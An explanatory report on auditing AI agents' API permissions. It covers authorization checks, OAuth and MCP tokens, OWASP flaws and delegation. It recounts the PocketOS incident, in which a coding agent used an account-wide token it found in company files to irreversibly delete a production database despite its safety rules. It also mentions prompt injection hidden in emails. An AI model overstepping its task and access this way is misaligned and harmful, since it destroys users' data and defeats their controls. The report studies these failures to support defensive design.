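# Auditing what AI agents can do through APIs: permissions, tests and evidence

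## How an agent's request reaches a system, and who decides whether it is allowed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, usually by calling other software. An agent in an accounts department might read invoices, match them to orders and pay them. It often reaches the systems that hold those records through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another.

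Auditing an agent's access means checking, against stated requirements, what the agent can do through APIs and whether the limits on it hold. Computer security has dealt with this problem for half a century, and agents have made it larger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A growing share of those tools take actions. At Honeycomb, a software company, agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries each month, according to a company executive quoted in a release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Neither figure measures how much of the traffic to business systems comes from agents, because a published tool may have no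 users and Honeycomb is one firm with technical customers.

### The path of one request

Suppose an invoicing service has two customers, companies A and B. An employee of A, who is allowed to read and pay A's invoices, uses an agent. The service numbers all invoices in a single series, in which invoice 1041 belongs to A and 1042 to B.

The employee types an instruction to pay the invoices due this week. The software around the model passes this instruction to the model with a list of tools. Each tool is a named function with a description and a specification of its arguments. Here, one tool lists invoices, one reads an invoice and one pays an invoice. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In this case the function is "pay invoice" and the argument is 1041.

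In OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the model returns only the function's name and its arguments. Nothing happens at the invoicing service until the application's own code runs the function. The application then sends the result back to the model, which either gives a final answer or proposes more calls. Paying forty invoices one at a time takes at least forty tool calls.

The application then turns the tool call into an API request, which might begin like this:

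```
POST /invoices/1041/payments
Authorization: Bearer 7f3c91...
```

The top line names the operation and the invoice. The line below it contains a token, a credential the caller presents with a request. The model chose the operation and supplied the number 1041. The application added the token, which need not appear in any text the model reads or writes. In this arrangement, the model can propose paying the wrong invoice by mistake, but it cannot change whose credential goes with the request.

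An API gateway may stand between the application and the service. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a gateway as the component that matches each request to its destination, applies policies such as authentication and rate limits, and routes the request onward. A gateway could confirm that the token is genuine and that A has not used up its hourly quota. But it may have no access to the invoicing database, which records whether invoice 1041 belongs to A.

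The request then reaches the receiving system, the service that holds the data or performs the action. The invoicing service checks the token, decides whether this caller may pay this invoice, and either makes the payment or returns an error. The application passes the outcome back to the model.

Now suppose the model had written 1042 instead, perhaps because it misread a document or followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in an email (prompt injection). Every step before the last would have gone as it did for 1041, because the request is well formed, the token is genuine, and the employee may pay invoices. Only a comparison of the invoice's owner with the caller's company distinguishes the two requests. This comparison is an example of object-level authorization, which checks that the caller may access the particular record named in the request.

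Careful tool design reduces this risk a little. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. An application that follows this advice would take the customer's identity from the employee's login and give the model no field where it could enter "B". But the model still has to supply an invoice number, so the ownership check is still necessary.

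### Identity, permission and enforcement

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines whether that caller may perform this operation on this object. When A's agent asks to pay invoice 1042, which belongs to B, authentication should succeed and authorization should fail. A service whose developers treated the two as one step would pay the invoice.

An agent's request raises the questions of authentication and authorization twice, once for the calling software and once for the person it acts for. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend that every service authenticate and authorize the calling software, then authenticate the end user and check that user's right to the particular resource. For invoice 1041, the service would first check that the call comes from A's agent application and that this application may use the payment function. It would then check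 which employee the agent is working for and whether that employee may pay 1041. These checks presuppose delegation, which gives an agent limited authority to act for someone while keeping both identities visible.

The same guidance sorts authorization failures into missing, incorrect and insufficient checks, and the invoicing service could suffer from any of them:

- With a missing check, the service validates the token and never looks up who owns the invoice.
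- With an incorrect check, it looks up the wrong thing. For instance, it confirms that the employee may pay 1041, the number in the request's address, and then pays 1042, a number in the request's body.
- With an insufficient check, the employee rightly gets access to invoice 1041, but the response includes a field of internal notes that the service's staff never meant customers to read.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "authority" for everything a person or program may access or bring about, and "permission" for one specific allowed operation. A "grant" gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions, and an "approval" is an explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. For example, the employee of A has authority over all of A's invoices. Telling the agent to pay this week's invoices grants it part of that authority, and clicking to confirm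 one large payment is an approval. The paper also distinguishes the availability of a tool from authorization to use it. An auditor who reads only the agent's tool list can see that the agent can attempt a payment, but not whether the service would refuse it.

Deciding whether to allow a request is also separate from enforcing that decision. The enforcement point is the component that allows or blocks a request according to the authorization decision, and it may be a different component from the one that made the decision. Either can fail on its own. A's administrators may have written a correct rule that an old data-export function never checks, or every function may apply a rule that is wrong. An auditor therefore has to examine the rule and also look for ways to bypass it.

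The language model should do neither job. Surapani and colleagues write that "the model proposes", while the surrounding system has to authenticate, decide and enforce. They accept that training can make models propose forbidden actions less often, and consider this a useful first filter. But a model complies only with some probability, and its compliance leaves no record of a policy decision that anyone could inspect afterwards. Instructing the agent to touch only A's invoices will make a call for 1042 rarer, but something else has to stop the call if it comes anyway. Where to put that check is a design choice with trade-offs.

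### Keys, tokens, scopes and MCP

The simplest credential is an API key, a fixed secret string that a service issues to a customer and that the customer's software sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use it. As Surapani and colleagues point out, the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one that presents the same key. Keys also tend to cover a whole account, and people change or cancel them irregularly.

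OAuth is a widely used framework for giving an application limited access without giving it the user's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the next version, describes how this works. The application asks for access, the user approves the request at an authorization server, and the server issues an access token with a limited lifetime. The application then presents the token to the receiving system. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. The draft recommends tokens that also require the sender to prove possession of a secret, so that a stolen token is useless without it.

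A token's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits. In OAuth, the scope is a list of short strings, which for A's agent might be `invoices:read invoices:pay`. Whoever runs the authorization server, not OAuth, defines what these strings mean, and the receiving system has to enforce them. The string `invoices:pay` doesn't exclude B's invoices, so only the invoicing service's own code can prevent A's agent from paying them.

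The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes the connection between an agent and its tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project. The agent's application contains an MCP client, which sends tool calls to an MCP server, and the server runs the tool or calls the system behind it. Since the July 2026 version, calls over the web carry the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can authorize a call without reading its body. In the published sample, the arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only the name could block or allow all payments but could not distinguish 1041 from 1042.

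Authorization is optional in MCP, so an auditor who knows only that an agent reaches a system through MCP can't tell whether anyone checks its calls. For servers that support authorization over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a token with every request, and the server must confirm that the token was meant for it. The server returns a 401 error if the token is missing or invalid, and a 403 error if the token is valid but doesn't grant enough permission.

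When a server returns a 403 because a token's scope is insufficient, the specification encourages a client acting for a user to request a new token that covers the missing scope and everything the client had requested before. An agent's token can therefore gain scope after each such refusal during a session, if the user and the authorization server agree each time. To establish what an agent could do at a given time, an auditor needs the scope of the token it held then, which may be broader than the scope it started with.

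### Two principles from 1975

Much of the reasoning about agents' permissions rests on *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder from the era of shared mainframes. It sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information, two of which recur in almost every discussion of agents.

The principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the permissions their work requires. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline whose reservation clerks may book and cancel for passengers they can name, but may not print the passenger list. They argue that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces auditing work, since fewer programs could have caused a given misuse. So an agent that only reports on A's overdue invoices should hold a token that lets it read invoices but not make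 payments.

The principle is harder to apply when the program chooses its own method. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent can reach one goal by several routes, which call for different permissions, and that it may choose a route only after seeing some intermediate results. Whoever grants the permissions therefore has to do so while what "the work needs" is still partly unknown. Granting broad permissions avoids interruptions but leaves the agent with powers it may never use.

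Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to be skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. OAuth can rely on an earlier check in this way. Policies need to be evaluated only when the authorization server creates a token, and the receiving system can then just validate the token, which Hardt and colleagues present as an advantage.

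In the invoicing example, suppose the employee's agent obtains a token at 11:45 that lasts an hour, and at noon A withdraws the employee's right to make payments. Unless someone also revokes the token and the service can learn of it, a service that only validates tokens will go on paying invoices until 12:45. The service checks every request in that interval, but against an outdated decision. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the interval. The draft also allows the receiving system to query the authorization server about a token, which adds an exchange between the two. How long an interval is tolerable depends on what the agent can do in it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a departure from one is a reason to look closer, though the designer may have a good reason for it.

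### Three activities called auditing

People use "audit" to mean testing a control, examining evidence that it operated, or monitoring live activity. These answer different questions, and people can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

A test checks whether a control would stop a forbidden request. The tester uses the employee's token to request invoice 1042 and expects a refusal. The tester should also request invoice 1041 and expect success, because a broken service would refuse both requests. Chandramouli and Butcher warn that if a service answers "permission denied" for records that exist and "not found" for records that don't, an outsider can work out which records exist. A well-designed service may therefore answer "not found" for invoice 1042, so the tester needs to confirm that the invoice existed.

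An auditor examines evidence to find out whether the control operated over a period, on the requests that actually arrived. A log might show 12,000 requests from A's agent in one quarter, all for A's own invoices and all allowed. A service with a working ownership check would produce that log, but so would a service with no check if the agent never requested anyone else's invoices. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in 1975 that flaws that open improper access paths go unnoticed because normal use seldom includes attempts to use those paths. A dozen recorded refusals would be more informative than the 12,000 allowed requests, provided the log gives the reason for each refusal and nobody could have altered it.

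A test, by contrast, shows only what the service did with a particular request on a particular day, and an engineer may have switched off the check the following week. Zhou and Zhang similarly want evaluations in agent research to cover both what an agent was observed to do and what unauthorized effects remained possible. They also note that completing a task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority. An agent might pay all of A's invoices on time but also read B's along the way.

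Monitoring is meant to detect problems as they happen. A monitor might raise an alarm when A's agent begins to request invoice numbers one after another, including many that are not A's. This can catch misuse that no tester thought of and prompt someone to cancel the token. Its value depends on how quickly someone responds and whether the action can be undone. Surapani and colleagues point out that logging after the fact supports an audit but cannot prevent an irreversible effect. If the agent has already paid the wrong invoice, an alarm may stop the next payment, but A will have to ask for its money back.

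## Restrictions in the user interface and permissions enforced by the API

Developers built most business software for people to use through screens, and they built many of the limits on those people into the screens. An employee of company A who opens the invoicing service sees only A's invoices and has no delete button. An administrator has that button, but must type the invoice number to confirm a deletion and can click "undo" for a minute afterwards.

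The hidden button, the filtered list, the typed confirmation and the delay may or may not also restrict an agent, depending on how the developers built them. An interface-only restriction applies only to actions that someone takes through a particular program, such as a web page or a phone app, usually because that program's code imposes it. The receiving system applies a permission enforced by the API to every request, whichever program sent it. An agent that calls the API directly doesn't use the web page or app, so interface-only restrictions don't affect it, and its user may not realize this.

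Security specialists knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, describes servers that rely on the client, the program that sends the requests, to protect them. In one of its examples, a server accepts one command to log in and another to change an address. The official client sends the address change only after a successful login, and only for the user who logged in. The server doesn't check that the address belongs to that user, so anyone who writes a client without the login step can change anybody's address.

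MITRE assumes an attacker who tampers with the client. An agent can cause the same failure without tampering or bad intent, because it is a different client. Its developer may never have seen the web page or copied its checks.

When the caller is an agent, the client side includes not only screens but also the tool list, the written instructions to the model and any "Allow this action?" dialog in the agent's application. The invoicing service receives the same request whether or not that dialog appeared.

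Client-side checks still give users quick feedback, and MITRE notes that they can help detect intruders, because a request that the official client would have blocked may come from an attacker. That signal is harder to interpret when legitimate agents send such requests too. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, accepts client-side checks as a convenience for users but says they must never decide whether someone gets access.

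### What a test through the screen can show

Suppose an employee of company A opens a page that lists the company's forty invoices. The service could send only those forty to the browser, or it could send every customer's invoices and rely on the page's code to hide the rest. A tester logged in as that employee sees the same forty invoices either way. Clicking on each invoice, sorting the list and looking for a delete button will not reveal which design the developers chose.

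The page never sends the forbidden request, so the tester needs another way to send the receiving system a request for B's invoice 1042 and see whether it refuses. The "undo" link is ambiguous in the same way. The service may keep a deleted invoice for a minute, or the page may wait a minute before it sends the deletion, in which case an agent's deletion through the API takes effect at once.

A test through the screen can still prove that a control is missing. If invoice 1042 appears in A's list and opens when the tester clicks on it, the service has no working ownership check on that path. But if the tester finds nothing improper on the screen, the API might still return the invoice to anyone who requests it.

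Automated scanners send requests directly to the API but can still miss broken access control. Auth0's *Why Broken Access Control Still Dominates the OWASP Top 10 in 2026?* explains that many scanners treat a normal response containing a user's data as a success. They have no information about who owns which record, so they can't recognize the response as a breach. Auth0 has an interest in making this point because it sells authorization software. However, *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a joint advisory from the Australian and US government agencies ACSC, CISA and NSA, also warns that not all scanners can detect such flaws and that capable ones may need custom rules.

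### Object, function and property

OWASP (2023) lists ten API security risks, and Chandramouli and Butcher count three of them as authorization failures. These concern which records a caller may reach, which operations the caller may perform, and which fields of a record the caller may read or change. The first kind, a failure of object-level authorization, ranks first on OWASP's list, but the ranking does not measure frequency. Invicti's *What’s missing from the OWASP API Security Top 10 2023* reports that OWASP's call for data drew too few responses for a useful statistical analysis, so the project team relied on its study of incidents.

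In the invoicing example, suppose that A's employee may also edit the purchase-order reference on A's invoices, but that only the service's own staff may delete an invoice or change the amount due. The employee's screen never offers any of the following requests, and the API must refuse all of them when they arrive with her token:

```
GET    /invoices/1042
DELETE /invoices/1041
PATCH  /invoices/1041   {"reference": "PO-77", "amount_due": 0}
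```

The GET request tests **object-level authorization** because the employee is allowed to read invoices, but invoice 1042 belongs to B. OWASP advises considering this check in every function that uses an identifier from the user to access data. A service can build the check into its database query by searching only the caller's records. In this case, it searches for invoice 1042 among A's invoices and finds nothing. Auth0 recommends this pattern because it still works when a developer forgets to write a separate check.

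Developers do forget to check ownership, often in only one function. Shopware, an online-shop platform, had a flaw in 2026 that closely resembles the invoicing example. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-48016* (2026), a public vulnerability record, the payment function accepted an order number from the caller without checking whose order it was, so an ordinary customer could trigger the payment process for someone else's order. The function for viewing orders did enforce ownership, so a tester who tried only that one would have concluded that the control worked. The record lists no known exploitation, and Shopware has fixed the flaw.

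According to the joint advisory, other flaws of this type led to a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million financial files from one US company, including bank statements and mortgage documents.

People often suggest replacing numbers like 1041 and 1042 with long random identifiers that nobody can guess. The agencies recommend this but say these identifiers should not serve as the security mechanism. According to OWASP's cheat sheet, too, hiding identifiers is generally not enough. An agent has especially little need to guess, because it may find B's invoice identifier in a forwarded email or a log file.

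The DELETE request tests **function-level authorization**, the check that the caller may perform this operation at all. Invoice 1041 belongs to A, so an object-level check would allow the request, but the service must refuse it because only staff may delete invoices. *API 05:2023*, a summary of this risk on the website APIsecurity.io, describes the underlying mistake as relying on the client to call only the functions meant for its type of user. OWASP's entry *Broken Function Level Authorization* lists questions for developers, including whether a user can perform a sensitive action just by changing GET to DELETE, and whether someone can reach another group's function by guessing an address such as `/api/v1/users/export_all`.

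An agent could send such a request while carrying out an ordinary task. Many APIs use the same address for reading and deleting a record, and a model that has learned this convention might try DELETE when someone asks it to tidy up duplicate invoices. The cheat sheet's general remedy is to deny access by default, so that a new function is closed to everyone until its developers state who may use it. If a developer forgets to do so, users may complain that they can't use the function, but the mistake doesn't give anyone unauthorized access.

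The PATCH request tests **property-level authorization**, the check that the caller may read or change the particular fields involved. The employee may edit A's invoices, so both the record and the operation are allowed. But the web form only lets the employee change the reference, and the request also sets the amount due to zero. OWASP's entry *Broken Object Property Level Authorization* covers both writing to a field the user should not be able to change, formerly called mass assignment, and reading a sensitive field, formerly called "excessive data exposure". Mass assignment typically occurs when the server's code copies every field in a request into the stored record.

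Agents make both versions more likely. Software often updates a record by fetching all of it, changing one field and sending everything back. If a model misreads the amount while doing this, it submits a change to a field that no human user could have edited through the interface. A web page may also display only five fields of an invoice when the server's response contains twelve, including the internal notes from the earlier example. A person looking at the page sees only those five, but the model receives all twelve if the application passes it the full response.

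For write requests, Auth0 suggests that the service check the fields against a list of expected ones and reject any request that contains others. The service could instead ignore the extra fields and save the rest. Rejection is easier to audit because it leaves a refusal in the log and the caller learns that the change did not happen.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to run their businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. The case is useful because both companies published accounts of it, and because Railway's user interface and API treated the same action differently.

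The customer's version comes from PocketOS's chief executive, Jer Crane. According to his account, as reported in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of data storage, using an API token it found elsewhere in the company's files. The request contained one operation, `volumeDelete`, and one volume identifier. Crane, who posts on X as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

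Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately and the customer could not undo it. The API handled the agent's request the same way it would have handled one from a deployment script.

The 48-hour window was therefore an interface-only restriction, although Railway's servers presumably handled the delay. It protected only people who used the dashboard. A tester who deleted a volume in the dashboard and then restored it would have correctly found that the dashboard allowed recovery, but would not have learned whether the API did.

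None of OWASP's three authorization flaws seems to have been involved, because the volume belonged to PocketOS and the token permitted deletion. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace (a team's shared area), or one project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment. It also offered OAuth for outside applications acting on a user's behalf. The service enforced the token's permissions, but they were far too wide because the token covered the entire account, the broadest type available.

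#### Where the accounts differ

Crane's and Railway's accounts of the token differ mostly in emphasis. Crane says that PocketOS created it only to add and remove web domains, that Railway did not warn that it could do more, and that PocketOS would never have stored it had it known. Abdelwahab replies that a suitable scope existed, but concedes that Railway's process did not make that choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

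It isn't clear that any of the narrower tokens would have stopped the request. Abdelwahab describes the workspace and project tokens by where they work, and mentions granular permissions only for OAuth. If the domains belonged to the production environment, PocketOS would have needed a token that worked there, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that such a token couldn't have deleted volumes. A token that permitted only domain operations would have stopped the request in any environment.

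The conflict over the backups is sharper. Crane wrote that the single call had also deleted "all volume-level backups". gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a summary of Crane's post, quotes a supporting line from Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. The company resumed work from it and began reconstructing the missing bookings from emails, calendars and payment records.

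Abdelwahab says instead that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up its own. Railway recovered the data after first indicating that it could not. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 message announcing the recovery. Abdelwahab does not specify which copies Railway used.

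Both accounts can be accurate if one describes what the customer could do and the other describes what the provider's staff could do. Even Railway's *Changelog #0288*, which announced the later fix, says that the old API call removed volumes "with no recovery path". What the customer could do matters more to an auditor. PocketOS could not see or test the disaster backups, and spent days not knowing whether they would help. Someone assessing PocketOS before the incident could have treated those backups only as a supplier's assurance.

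The two sides also differ on what failed. Crane blamed both vendors but called Railway's failures "arguably worse" than Cursor's, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Abdelwahab stresses that Railway already had protections and that the agent bypassed them through a "legacy endpoint". But the same post says the API had always worked this way and that customers' deployment scripts relied on it, so the endpoint was hardly forgotten. Chandramouli and Butcher warn that old APIs in general can fall behind current protections while callers still use them.

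Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied publicly, as gu-log quotes him, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Railway runs continuous tests on its own built-in agent, whose destructive operations wait for a user to review them. If Cooper meant those tests, they could all have passed while the API still deleted volumes immediately, because they tested a different route.

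### Whether an API can ask for confirmation

One possible objection is that these restrictions don't belong in an API. APIs let programs act without a person present, so a script running overnight has nobody to answer "Are you sure?", and a program that can request a deletion can also confirm it. On this view, the provider should carry out valid requests, and callers should protect their tokens and check what they are deleting. Abdelwahab describes the API's contract in much the same way, with the caller authenticating and requesting an operation, which then runs.

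Even if Railway had adopted the simplest remedy and required `confirm=true` in each deletion request, the agent would probably have read the error message and added the parameter. Typing a confirmation interrupts people and gives someone who clicked the wrong button a moment to notice, but a model can fill in the parameter like any other.

But PocketOS had relied on the caller's care. Crane says that the company had given its agent explicit safety rules, and that these failed along with Cursor's own safeguards. The objection also doesn't account for controls that work without anyone present. Some are access controls, which determine whether this caller's request may take effect. Others leave the caller's permission unchanged and make mistakes less likely or less harmful.

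| Control | What happens to a mistaken deletion | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Separate permission for deletion | The service refuses it unless the token includes that permission | Access control |
| Two-step request, confirmed by another person | It waits until that person approves | Access control |
| Two-step request, confirmed by the same caller | The caller gets a chance to notice the mistake | Reduces mistakes |
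| Dry run | The caller sees the effects first, if it asks | Reduces mistakes |
| Delayed deletion | It goes ahead, but someone can reverse it for a time | Limits damage |

Railway adopted **delayed deletion**. Within days of the incident, it changed the API so that a deleted volume remains recoverable for 48 hours, as in the dashboard, and delayed the deletion of backups too. Callers send the same request as before, so existing scripts keep working, except perhaps those that need the data gone at once. This largely answers the objection, since the contract with callers hardly changed.

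The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. The token that deletes a volume also shouldn't be able to empty the trash, because an agent trying to free space might do both. Some actions have no equivalent of a trash folder. The service can hold a payment for a day before sending it, but it can't undo the disclosure once it has sent B's invoice to A's agent.

In a **two-step request**, the caller first describes the deletion and receives a summary with a short-lived code, and nothing happens until someone sends the code back. For the invoicing service, this might look as follows:

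```
POST /deletions   {"customer": "A", "before": "2024-01-01"}
  reply: 312 invoices, 9 of them unpaid; code k7Q2, valid 10 minutes
POST /deletions/k7Q2/confirm
```

The service should tie the code to those 312 invoices. If it repeated the search at confirmation, it might delete an invoice that was not in the summary. The summary can help even when the same agent sends both requests, because the agent may not have known that 9 of the invoices were unpaid. In the PocketOS case, a reply that the volume held production data might have corrected the agent's assumption, though it might equally have made no difference.

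Confirmation is a much stronger control when it has to come from someone else, using a credential that the agent does not hold. G5 Cybersecurity reproduces a requirement from an older edition of OWASP's verification standard that high-value applications use additional authorization, such as a further login, or divide duties between people. A script that runs at 3 a.m. then has to wait until morning for approval. That delay seems reasonable for deleting a production database but excessive for a temporary file, so the provider has to decide which operations need a second person's confirmation.

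A **dry run** reports what a request would do without doing it. Railway's closest equivalent is its staged changes, which collect modifications and show the differences for review before the user deploys them. Dry runs are usually optional in an API, and an agent that hasn't identified a risk has no reason to request one. If an agent sends a deletion request with `dryrun=true` instead of the correct `dry_run=true`, a service that ignores unknown parameters will carry out the deletion. Chandramouli and Butcher advise services to reject requests with unexpected fields, which would prevent this.

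**Separate permission for destructive operations** applies least privilege to the function. The invoicing service could define a scope `invoices:delete` and leave it out of every token unless someone specifically asks for it. Under the same rule, a token for managing domains would fail on `volumeDelete`, regardless of how the agent obtained the token or what it had inferred about the volume. This is the only control in the table that would have refused the PocketOS request. It would not stop an agent that is allowed to delete things from deleting the wrong one, so a provider would still want the delay.

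Railway's post lists further protections, but an auditor would need to check which ones the API enforces. Administrators can disable certain actions for ordinary members, but the policies available at the time covered only public domains and public network connections, not the deletion of volumes. Administrators can also restrict an environment so that ordinary members cannot view its settings or logs. Abdelwahab presents these measures as part of the user interface, and acknowledges that agents tend to use the API and MCP.

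Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which offers short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The tokens are an improvement, but a fixed tool list limits only the calls that pass through that server. The PocketOS agent could run commands and had found a token that worked on the API directly. An agent with that access can bypass the MCP server, just as this one bypassed the dashboard.

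## Whose authority an agent's request carries

The token the PocketOS agent found couldn't show Railway which program was calling or which person, if any, wanted the deletion. Other ways of giving an agent access provide more of this information.

### Four ways to identify the caller

Maria, an employee of company A, asks her agent to pay invoice 1041. The agent can present itself to the invoicing service in four ways:

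| Arrangement | What the service can check | Who appears in its log |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's own credential | Maria's permissions | `maria` |
| A shared service account | The account's permissions | `svc-agents` |
| The agent's own identity | This agent's permissions | `payables-agent` |
| A delegated token | Maria's permissions, the agent's permissions and the terms of the grant | `maria`, through `payables-agent` |

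If the agent uses **Maria's own credential**, such as her password or API key, the service applies her permissions in full. It will refuse to pay B's invoice 1042, because Maria isn't allowed to pay it. But it can't set a tighter limit for the agent than for Maria. The log entry is also the same whether she made a payment herself or the agent made it after misreading an email, so the log can't be used to prove who made it if she later denies doing so. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, lists credential sharing among the poor practices that agents could revive, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*.

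A service account belongs to software, not a person. A **shared service account** sends many users' requests under one name, so it needs every permission that any of those users might require. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* describes an expenses system whose log shows that the agent's service account called the API, but not whose expense report led to the call. The agent's application may record who made the request, but an auditor then has to match the two logs, and the receiving system still had no user to check when it decided whether to allow the call.

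An agent with **its own identity** has an account that no person or other agent uses. The service can limit this agent to payments under $10,000, or cancel its access without affecting anyone else. Maria's name still doesn't appear in the log, which may be acceptable for an agent with one standing task and one owner but is a serious gap if forty people give the agent instructions. NIST published ten principles for agent identity in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity that is distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.

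A **delegated token** identifies both Maria and the agent. The service can refuse a payment because Maria lost her payment rights this morning, or because this agent is not allowed to make any payments. The service has to check both names, because if it checks only the user's name, it will treat the agent as Maria.

### Token exchange

The usual standard for obtaining such a token is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), written by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues and published by the Internet Engineering Task Force. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, a program gets a token that identifies only the user, so services that receive the token can't distinguish the program from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token records that the program is acting for the user.

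To request delegation, the agent's application sends the authorization server a token that represents Maria and another that represents the agent. It can also state which service it wants to call and what scope it needs. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and may issue a new token with contents like these:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.company-a.example",
  "aud":   "https://invoices.example",
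  "exp":   1796472000,
  "scope": "invoices:read invoices:pay",
  "sub":   "maria",
  "act":   { "sub": "payables-agent" }
}
```

The `sub` field names the subject, the person whose authority the token carries, and the `act` field names the actor, the program using that authority. The other fields give the issuer, the intended recipient, the expiry time and the scope. An application that sends only Maria's token can't obtain delegation, because the server has no second identity to record. Even when the application sends both identities, the server's policy determines whether the new token includes them. An auditor should therefore look at a decoded token, since "we use token exchange" could mean that the token names both Maria and the program, or only Maria.

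Maria's original token can also contain a `may_act` field, which names the program allowed to act for her. The server can use this field to reject an exchange that another program requests.

If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent and obtains another token for it, the new token's outer `act` field names the second agent, with the first nested inside as history. The standard requires the receiving system to ignore that history when deciding whether to allow access and to consider only the current actor and the token's top-level fields. Suppose `payables-agent` may pay at most $10,000 and hands a $50,000 invoice to `bank-agent`, which has no such limit. The nested entry for `payables-agent` will not stop the payment. For the limit to apply to `bank-agent` too, the authorization server has to write it into the new token.

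The standard also doesn't make the new token's validity depend on the old one's. If an administrator revokes Maria's original token, the exchanged token may keep working until it expires, unless the implementers have made revocation carry over. A revocation test that covers only the original token would not detect this.

The format of delegated tokens isn't fully settled either. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's proposal for a standard, notes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a note on the OAuth working group's mailing list, argues that an attacker could combine nested entries from several genuine tokens into a false history of delegation.

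### The intersection rule

When a request identifies both the user and the agent, the service can apply a simple rule. It allows the request only if the user may make it, the agent may make it and the grant covers it. If U, S and G are the sets of operations that the user, the agent software and the grant each permit, then

effective permission = U ∩ S ∩ G.

The token-exchange standard leaves such policies to each deployment. But the rule follows from Chandramouli and Butcher's advice to authorize both the calling software and the end user, with the grant added as a condition.

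To see what each set contributes, suppose that Maria may pay any of company A's invoices. The service has approved her agent for payments under $10,000 for any customer, because B's staff use it too. She has told it to pay invoices due this week. Four invoices are open:

| Invoice | Customer | Amount | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | A | $2,000 | This week |
| 1042 | B | $3,000 | This week |
| 1043 | A | $4,000 | Next month |
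| 1044 | A | $50,000 | This week |

The sets of payments are then

```
U = {1041, 1043, 1044}      A's invoices
S = {1041, 1042, 1043}      under $10,000
G = {1041, 1042, 1044}      due this week

U ∩ S ∩ G = {1041}
```

Leaving out any one set allows one more payment. Without U, the agent could pay B's invoice 1042. Without S, it could pay the $50,000 invoice, and without G, it could pay 1043 a month early. The result also depends on how precisely the grant is recorded. If the only record of Maria's instruction is the scope `invoices:pay`, G contains all four invoices, and the agent may pay both 1041 and 1043.

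A shared account breaks the rule because the service can check only the account's own permissions. If the account serves employees of both companies and has no payment limit, it can pay all four invoices, whoever is asking. The agent's application could check Maria's permissions before sending a request, but a bug in that check would expose B's invoices, and the service would lack the information to catch the mistake.

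Wing Security, which sells software for monitoring agents' access, gives an example in an article for The Hacker News. A company gave its marketing agent broad access to customer data so that the agent could serve people in several roles. A new employee with deliberately limited permissions asked the agent why customers were leaving and received detailed records that he could not have opened himself. The article doesn't name the company, so the case is better treated as an illustration than as a documented incident.

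The rule doesn't settle what to do when no user is present. Suppose the agent runs at 3 a.m. and pays whatever is due. If U is empty because nobody is logged in, the agent can do nothing. If the service drops U from the calculation, the agent can pay invoices 1041 and 1042, so someone must first narrow the agent's own permissions to A's invoices. Model Context Protocol allows for clients that act on their own behalf, but its specification doesn't cover how the authorization server that issues their tokens works.

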